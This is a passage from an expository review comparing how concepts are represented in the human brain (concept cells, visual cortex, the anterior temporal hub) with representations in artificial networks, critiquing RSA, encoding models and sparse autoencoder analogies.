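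Other tasks do change the firing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept cells in 12 patients. Of these, 33 also fired to other pictures, but only when the patient had to compare the picture with the cell's concept. This is compatible with a stable concept cell, since the patient presumably had that concept in mind. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* describes neurons that fired differently when particular words appeared a second time, which is harder to reconcile with stable concept cells because the words' meanings had not changed.

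The evidence that conflicts most with concept cells comes from natural speech. Yan, Hayden and their team recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients while they listened to 47 minutes of podcasts. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words, and their responses changed from story to story in all 15 patients. The team's simulated concept cells, which had narrow responses, did not match the data. But real concept cells often respond to associated concepts too, so the simulation may have been too simple to rule out concept cells.

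Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Rey and colleagues chose people to whom a neuron already responded and repeated each story 10 to 15 times. Yan, Hayden and their team used a statistical model to estimate each neuron's response to nouns in general. Different stories contain different nouns, which could change the estimate even if the neuron stayed the same. Yan and Hayden suggest that both kinds of coding lie on one continuum. Researchers could test this by finding a cell that responds to pictures of Aniston and then recording it during a podcast that mentions her in several contexts.

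### Distributed codes in visual cortex

Visual cortex uses distributed codes, in which each concept is a pattern of activity across many cells that also help represent other concepts. Its cells respond to categories more clearly than hippocampal cells do. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe neurons in the fusiform gyrus that respond to faces in general, and a neuron in the parahippocampal cortex that responded to a house, the Eiffel Tower and the Sydney Opera House.

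Because living and non-living things also activate different parts of the cortex, researchers can study such categories in healthy people with functional MRI. This method measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each probably containing more than 100,000 neurons, so it shows broad patterns but not what any one cell does. In *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, each category extended over several regions and partly overlapped with others.

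St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They define a concept manifold as the set of activity patterns for all images of a concept, such as dogs. To measure how well a brain area separates two concepts, they average the patterns for five images of each and assign a new image to the concept with the nearer average.

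A theory by Sorscher and colleagues predicts the error from the shapes of the manifolds. If two manifolds have the same size and their directions of variation do not overlap with each other or with the line between their centres, the theory reduces to

SNR = ½ S √(mD)

The error falls as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rises. S is the squared distance between the centres divided by the squared radius of the manifolds, m is the number of example images, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which each manifold varies. With S = 0.2, m = 5 and D = 25, the predicted error is about 13%. Doubling S reduces it to about 1.3%, but D would have to quadruple to 100 for the same reduction.

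St-Yves and colleagues found that the distance between concepts' centres accounts for most of the improvement in separating concepts from early to later visual areas. Concepts further apart in WordNet were easier to separate, and this relationship was stronger in the later areas. These WordNet results favour a hierarchical geometry, but they come from a model's predictions of brain activity, not directly from the scans. The measured activity covered only 12 broad categories. Visual similarity could also explain part of the pattern, because dogs look more like cats than like lorries.

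### The anterior temporal hub

Sight alone cannot show which things belong together. A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange, but taste, smell and touch link it to the orange (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026, *Controlled Semantic Cognition*). In the hub-and-spoke theory, brain areas for each sense are the spokes, and the anterior (front) temporal lobe is the hub that combines their information into concepts.

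The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which this region gradually deteriorates on both sides of the brain. Patients may lose the ability to name an orange and also forget that it needs peeling. Temporarily disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation also impairs healthy people's performance on tasks that depend on meaning. These findings show that the region matters for concepts in general, but not how it arranges them.

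Evidence about how the brain arranges concepts was confusing for years. Of 24 studies that compared similarities between brain patterns with similarities in meaning, 18 found no match between the two in the anterior temporal cortex. An earlier study with electrodes on the surface of that region did find a match, but a simple division between living and non-living things fit the data as well as a detailed table of similarities.

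In *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* (2024), Cox, Rogers and colleagues traced the problem to the method. They split the similarities among 100 items into independent dimensions. The first, which mainly separates living from non-living things, accounted for 81% of the variation, and the next two for about 4% each. A correlation with the full table of similarities is therefore weak evidence about the finer distinctions. The same caution applies to correlations with WordNet distances, in brains or in language models.

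Cox and colleagues instead predicted each item's position on every dimension separately. They found both the broad division between living and non-living things and finer distinctions within each group in the same surface recordings, made while people named line drawings. A hierarchy would produce this pattern, but a space with several graded dimensions need not be a tree.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores general knowledge in distributed, hierarchical form, while the hippocampus stores personal experiences through sparse and arbitrary links. The Aniston–Kudrow link fits this proposal, but the categories that Reber and colleagues found in hippocampal activity do not fit it easily. The evidence for the two regions also comes from different methods. Single-neuron recordings from the anterior temporal lobe are scarce, so much of the evidence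 for the hub comes from brain damage, scans and electrodes that pick up many neurons at once. Recording single neurons in both regions of the same patients, with the same pictures, would allow a fairer comparison.

### Word meaning in single neurons

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while 13 people listened to sentences. The participants were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. Of the 287 neurons, 48 responded selectively to categories such as food or actions. Their combined activity predicted a word's category correctly 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In one test, nine of the neurons became less selective when the same words came in random order, so their responses depended on context.

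Jamali and colleagues also report that the neurons reflect a hierarchy. They built a tree by grouping words with similar embeddings, and found that words further apart in the tree produced larger differences in firing (correlation 0.38). The tree is not necessarily a hierarchy of kinds, since their example of a closely linked pair is "ducks" and "eggs", and neither is a kind of the other.

Several studies suggest that relations between words are more stable than responses of single cells. Yan, Hayden and their team found that distances between nouns in hippocampal activity were partly preserved from one story to another (a correlation of 0.21, compared with about 0 for mismatched words). In people who speak English and Spanish, most neurons responded differently in the two languages, but "cat" and "dog" kept similar relative positions, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists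 discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*.

Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A geometric foundation for word meaning in the brain*, tested whether neural activity contains directions like the one from "king" to "queen" in word embeddings. They recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, while people listened to podcasts. Across 15 types of analogy, including gender, number and opposites, they found consistent directions in all three regions. For pronouns, the directions for number and grammatical case also combined independently. The step from "I" to "me" matches the step from "we" to "us", so changing number and case in either order gives the same result. Neurons that contributed most to one type of analogy tended to contribute less to others.

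This favours a flat set of independent attributes that combine to form a word's meaning, at least for the relations tested. It is not evidence against a taxonomy, because pairs such as "I" and "we" or "king" and "queen" don't link a category to one of its members. Some of the directions may also reflect sound, because most English plurals have similar endings. Irregular plurals such as "mice" would be a stricter test.

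## How far the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds

The brain has both selective single cells and population activity that follows categories, and artificial networks have a similar-looking combination of narrow latents and graded similarities. However, a brain and a network can score highly on existing measures of similarity even if they arrange their concepts differently, so each proposed parallel needs its own test.

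### Encoding models and similarity analysis

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Researchers give a person and a network the same words or pictures, then fit weights that turn the network's activation into a prediction of the response at one place in the brain. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, choose the weights w that minimise

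‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

Each row of X is the activation for one stimulus, and y lists the brain's responses. The second term penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to stimuli left out of the fit.

An encoding model is in effect a probe trained on brain responses instead of labels, and it has a similar weakness. It can give almost no weight to most of the activation, so a good score shows that the network contains information related to the brain's response, but not that the network and the brain organise that information in the same way.

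Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the organisation more directly. Researchers measure the distance between the representations of every pair of items in each system, then correlate the two lists of distances. They don't have to match neurons to coordinates, so RSA works for any two systems that receive the same items. The paper that introduced it had over 3,300 citations by 2025, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

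A person and a network can have matching distances between items but represent those items with different features. For example, a person might represent three items by whether they are animals and whether they hunt at night, while a network represents them by feathery texture and large eyes.

| Item | Person: animal | Person: hunts at night | Network: feathery texture | Network: large eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
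| owl | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| robin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both systems, the owl is 1 unit from the robin and 2.24 from the hammer, and the robin is 2 from the hammer. The two sets of distances therefore have a correlation of 1, although the systems have no feature in common. Adding a feather duster exposes the difference, because the person puts it with the hammer, at (0, 0), and the network puts it with the robin, at (2, 0). The correlation across the six distances between the four items falls to about −0.2.

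RSA can also miss differences when one feature dominates the activations. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learned two tasks perfectly. The easy task was to report one of 32 binary inputs, and the hard task was to decide whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature about 5%. RSA therefore made a network that performed both tasks look very similar to one that performed only the easy task, and very different from one that performed only the hard task.

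In a taxonomy, the division between living and non-living things could dominate in the same way and hide disagreement about everything below it. This division dominated the similarities that Cox and colleagues analysed.

### The case for shared representations

Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, came to interpretability from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field searched for a dictionary of small image patterns that could rebuild photographs of natural scenes with only a few patterns active at a time. The patterns they found resembled the edges at particular angles that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) traces SAEs back to this work.

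The 1996 result was informative because the method did not specify edges. An SAE's training penalty, however, directly encourages sparsity, so the fact that few latents fire at once is not evidence that a language model resembles the brain. A match between what latents and brain cells respond to would be stronger evidence.

Other evidence comes from agreement between vision and language. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026), 63 people arranged 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes were close together, then did the same with 100 captions describing those scenes. After averaging over all participants, the distances between photographs had a correlation of 0.78 with the distances between captions. The average correlation was only 0.16 when one person's photograph distances were compared with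 another person's caption distances. The higher figure reflects what the group has in common, because averaging removes both noise and real differences between people.

Simkova and colleagues then used these judgments to predict brain scans of eight other people looking at the photographs. The predictions were best in middle and high-level visual areas, where the correlation peaked at 0.363 for judgments of photographs and 0.353 for judgments of captions. They also compared two networks with the same design and the same training photographs. One learned to output a language model's summary vector for the caption, and the other learned to output category labels. The network trained on caption vectors matched people's judgments better, and this advantage must come from what the networks learned to output.

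Some researchers explain such agreement with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". *MAME*, a 2026 study of human and machine vision, mentions it as a possible reason why people and networks agree well on high-level image features.

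Language models also predict activity in brain areas that respond to a concept however it is presented. Ryskina and colleagues used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts as highlighted words in sentences, in clouds of related words and next to pictures. An area counted as consistent if it responded strongly to the same concepts in all three formats. Across 360 areas, 15 language and vision-language models predicted activity better in the more consistent areas. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also predicted activity in some visual areas that respond to images but not consistently to concepts.

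The overall trend remained when the researchers adjusted for noise. This adjustment matters because consistent areas might be easier to predict just because their signals are less noisy. The trend also held in a region on the underside of the brain where the models' predictions did not depend on how strongly the tissue responded to language. These results support the view that language models capture something about concepts and not only about words. They provide little evidence about hierarchy, because the 180 concepts, which include "seafood", "disturb" and "great", do not form a taxonomy.

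### Different features behind similar judgments

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared how people and VGG-16, an image classifier, pick the odd one out of three pictures. They used 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects and simulated 20 million choices by the network. For each simulated choice, they paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They then found a small number of dimensions that predicted the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

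The RSA correlation between people and the network was 0.55. However, most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food, while more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round or green, or combined meaning and appearance. The raters who classified the dimensions did not know which came from people. Other networks had a similar visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

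Dimensions that seemed to match also differed in detail. People's "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals, but the matching dimension in VGG-16 was very low for some animals and high for some cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

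These results are strong evidence that a moderate RSA score does not prove shared concepts. They are weaker evidence that human vision works differently from VGG-16, because the human choices were deliberate judgments about similarity. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely mainly on visual features when they recognise an object.

Predicting brain activity has similar problems. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* summarises the objection by Bowers and colleagues (2023) that researchers have not adequately tested image networks against the findings of cognitive science. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one feature of an image at a time and check whether people and networks react alike. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports an experiment of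 this kind, in which people and networks did react alike, but notes that the image itself, rather than any mechanism inside the network, may explain the agreement.

Neuroscientists also do not know which aspects of brain activity matter. Brain-Score, a benchmark described in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, combines tests of how well a network predicts primates' neural responses and behaviour. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* warned in 2021 that if the brain's code does not depend on exact firing rates, a network could predict those rates well and still capture only a side effect.

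Flexible encoding models make it even harder to tell networks apart. Ryskina and colleagues found no strong differences among their 15 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion weights. They attribute this to selecting the best layer of each model and tuning the penalty α separately for each fit. When very different models score about equally well, researchers cannot tell from the scores which feature of a model makes it resemble the brain.

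### Universal representations or a shared human world

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why brains and networks have similar representations. "Umwelt" is a term from biology for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet but not red. On this view, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they have similar senses, experiences, goals and physical limits.

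Researchers disagree mainly about how to interpret the differences between systems. Bosch and colleagues argue that many of these differences are systematic. If all capable systems were approaching one ideal representation, the remaining differences should instead be errors particular to each system. Most conventionally trained vision networks, for instance, rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do. Networks trained on different tasks also develop different representations.

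This is good evidence against the claim that every difference is noise. It does not refute the weaker claim that systems with enough data and capacity share some representations, and Bosch and colleagues accept that some may be universal. The evidence from bees also does not show what would happen with unlimited data. Bosch and colleagues think a bee with a larger brain would still not see the world as people do, but they consider such hypotheticals unhelpful for explaining actual differences.

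They also point out that the networks in these studies learn from photographs people took, categories people chose and text people wrote. Both hypotheses therefore predict that the networks will resemble people, so finding a human-like taxonomy in a language model does not show which is right. Representations of birds may cluster because birds share real properties, or because people write about them in similar ways.

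Bosch and colleagues recommend studying networks whose training data is less human, such as echolocation signals. For taxonomies, researchers could train models on text from languages that group animals differently. Categories that varied with the language would support the Umwelt hypothesis, while convergence on the same categories across all the models would favour universality.

### Concept cells and SAE latents

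Concept cells and SAE latents both respond to a small share of inputs, and researchers name both after the inputs that activate them. The share of units active at a time is also similar, but this is not evidence of a common code, because researchers choose an SAE's sparsity. A concept activates an estimated 0.2% to 1% of cells in the human medial temporal lobe. In an SAE that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 41 of about 16,000 latents, or roughly 0.25%, fired at a time.

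RSA cannot test the analogy, because its result does not depend on which unit responds to which concept. Suppose two units represent "owl" as (1, 0) and "hammer" as (0, 1), so each unit responds to one concept. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both concepts, but the distance between the concepts is still 1.41. An encoding model like the one Ryskina and colleagues used would also give the same predictions before and after the rotation.

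*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for artificial networks. "Translation" means that researchers can convert one network's activations into another's through their SAE dictionaries, while "concept consistency" means that individual concepts match one to one. In the paper's experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other. Good predictions of brain activity therefore do not imply that a network's latents have counterparts among brain cells.

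Researchers have also compared individual neurons in language models with the brain. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked in Llama 3 8B for neurons that help to predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They trained a classifier to identify the next word's part of speech from these neurons, and they liken the pattern to findings from patients with brain damage. But a classifier can detect many properties in a network even if the network isn't organised around them. The parallel with brain damage would be closer if disabling the "noun" neurons made the model worse at nouns but not at verbs, and disabling the "verb" neurons did the opposite.

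If latents are like concept cells such as the Jennifer Aniston cell, which also responded to one of her co-stars, many should respond to a few associated people or things but not to the whole category. Researchers could test this by showing the same pictures to patients and to a model that accepts images, then comparing the pairs of pictures that activate the same cell with the pairs that activate the same latent.

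### Brain regions and "lobes"

Brain areas with related functions are often close together, and Li and colleagues looked for something similar among the latents of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which latents fired within the same 256 tokens of text, across 50,000 documents, and grouped those that tended to fire together into what they call "lobes". With two lobes, one was most active on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

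Li and colleagues grouped the latents into lobes without using their vectors, so they could test whether latents in the same lobe also pointed in similar directions. They compared the lobes with groups based on the vectors alone, and the match exceeded that for shuffled labels by 954 standard deviations. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its vector, and its performance exceeded that for random vectors by 74 standard deviations.

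These numbers are too large to be due to chance, but that does not make the groups similar to brain regions. Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because code and prose contain different tokens. If an SAE trained on a randomised copy of Gemma had equally clear lobes, the lobes would reflect the text rather than what the model had learned.

"Close together" also means different things in a brain and in activation space. Neighbouring brain cells share a piece of tissue, and long connections between distant cells take up space and use energy. Two similar vectors use the same coordinates as any other pair, so their similarity saves no wiring. The lobes are also groups of document types, whereas brain regions such as the auditory cortex carry out particular functions. Li and colleagues call their analogies "playful" and say they are not meant to be precise.

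### Processing stages and layers

Some of the best evidence for a parallel in processing comes from the timing of brain responses. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded activity from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the same words to GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. For each layer, they fitted encoding models at many moments before and after each word and noted when these models best predicted the brain activity.

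Later layers best predicted later brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, a language region, the correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best prediction was 0.85. It was 0.92 and 0.93 in two regions of the temporal lobe, but a region near the auditory cortex showed no clear pattern. In the temporal pole, the first layer best predicted activity about 100 milliseconds before the start of a word, and the last layer best predicted activity about 400 milliseconds after it. These figures are for words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, but Goldstein and colleagues report the same pattern for other words and for Llama 2.

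Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 48 layers are not 48 independent pieces of evidence. A more informative check tested whether early layers simply represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between them a blend of the two. The researchers created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers, and the real layers tracked the timing significantly better. A sequence of hand-built features, from speech sounds to grammar and meaning, did not clearly follow the timing.

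The comparison matches a model's layers to successive moments within one brain area, not to a series of areas. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a brain area may work more like a recurrent network, which reuses the same connections at each step. They also cite evidence that a layer's function can change with the input, so matching the order of layers to the order of brain responses does not show what the model or the brain computes at each stage.

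In vision, the parallel between layers and brain areas depends on the network. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely the layers of 29 image networks corresponded, in order, to the areas of the visual cortex. Networks that recognised images better tended to have a less brain-like order. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that the layer closest to human behaviour was the last one in every convolutional network (a type that scans images with small filters), but a middle one in transformers trained on images with captions. *MAME* found that people and networks differed on low-level features, even though the visual cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks.

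Neuroscientists do not agree on what makes one brain area higher than another. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, distinguish two meanings of "hierarchy". In the representational sense, an area is higher if it represents more complex information. The visual area V4 is above the primary visual cortex because it represents categories of colour, not just wavelengths. In the topological sense, an area is higher if it has more influence on the rest of the brain's network. V4 is in the middle of the visual hierarchy in the representational sense, but it has more connections than any other area in one map of the macaque brain. Anyone who claims that a network's layers match "the brain's hierarchy" therefore has to specify which hierarchy they mean.

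### Human and model taxonomies

Neither of those hierarchies is a taxonomy. A brain area can be high in both hierarchies without representing "animal" as the parent of "bird", so evidence about layers and brain areas cannot show whether people and models organise categories in the same way.

Studies of similarity judgments come closer, but an overall score is a poor measure of agreement at the narrower levels of a taxonomy. Suppose the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out task fell evenly into 27 broad categories. Only about one random triplet in 729 would have all three objects from the same category, or about 6,400 of the 4.7 million choices. Those would test distinctions such as owls versus herons, while the rest would mostly test whether the network matches human judgments about broad categories or unrelated things.

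Researchers can compare people and networks at each level of a hierarchy by choosing triplets for that level. An owl, a trout and an oak test the division between animals and plants, an owl, a heron and a trout test the one between birds and fish, and two species of owl with a heron test a division within birds. Separate scores for each level would show whether a network agrees with people about animals and plants but groups birds by colour. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) address comparisons at more than one level in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*.

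Networks designed to form human-like concepts match the similarities between human concepts only weakly. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to judge whether a photograph belongs to a given category, with each category represented by 20 learned numbers. They averaged the distances between concepts over 30 trained copies, and these averages correlated at 0.14 and 0.29 with two models of human concepts. For individual copies, the average correlations were below 0.1. All these correlations were reliably above zero, but they leave most of the human structure unexplained.

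When Guo and colleagues trained the network on a smaller collection of photographs, it formed sensible groups of people, animals, trees and furniture. But it also linked mushrooms and snails, which tend to appear against similar backgrounds. The researchers displayed the groups with hierarchical clustering, which arranges any set of vectors in a tree, so the tree itself is not evidence that the network learned a taxonomy.

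### Which analogies make predictions

Haueis and Margulies argue that a scientific term is useful if it picks out a measurable property that helps researchers describe, classify, explain or predict something. By that standard, the four analogies need predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Analogy | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and processing stages | Later layers best predict later brain responses, for new stories and new models | Blended layers track the timing equally well |
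| Model and human taxonomies | People and models make similar choices at every level | They agree about animals and plants but not about birds and fish |
| Latents and concept cells | The same pairs of associated pictures share latents and cells | Pairs that share a cell are no more likely than other pairs to share a latent |
| Lobes and brain regions | Silencing the code lobe impairs code but not conversation | Silencing other latents that are equally active on code does the same damage |

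Of the four analogies, only the layer analogy has passed a demanding test of its prediction, and only for the timing of language processing. The comparison of taxonomies is just as testable and matters more for the question of hierarchy, but it needs scores for each level. Testing the concept-cell analogy requires showing people and models the same pictures. "Lobe" is so far only a name for latents that fire together and have similar vectors.
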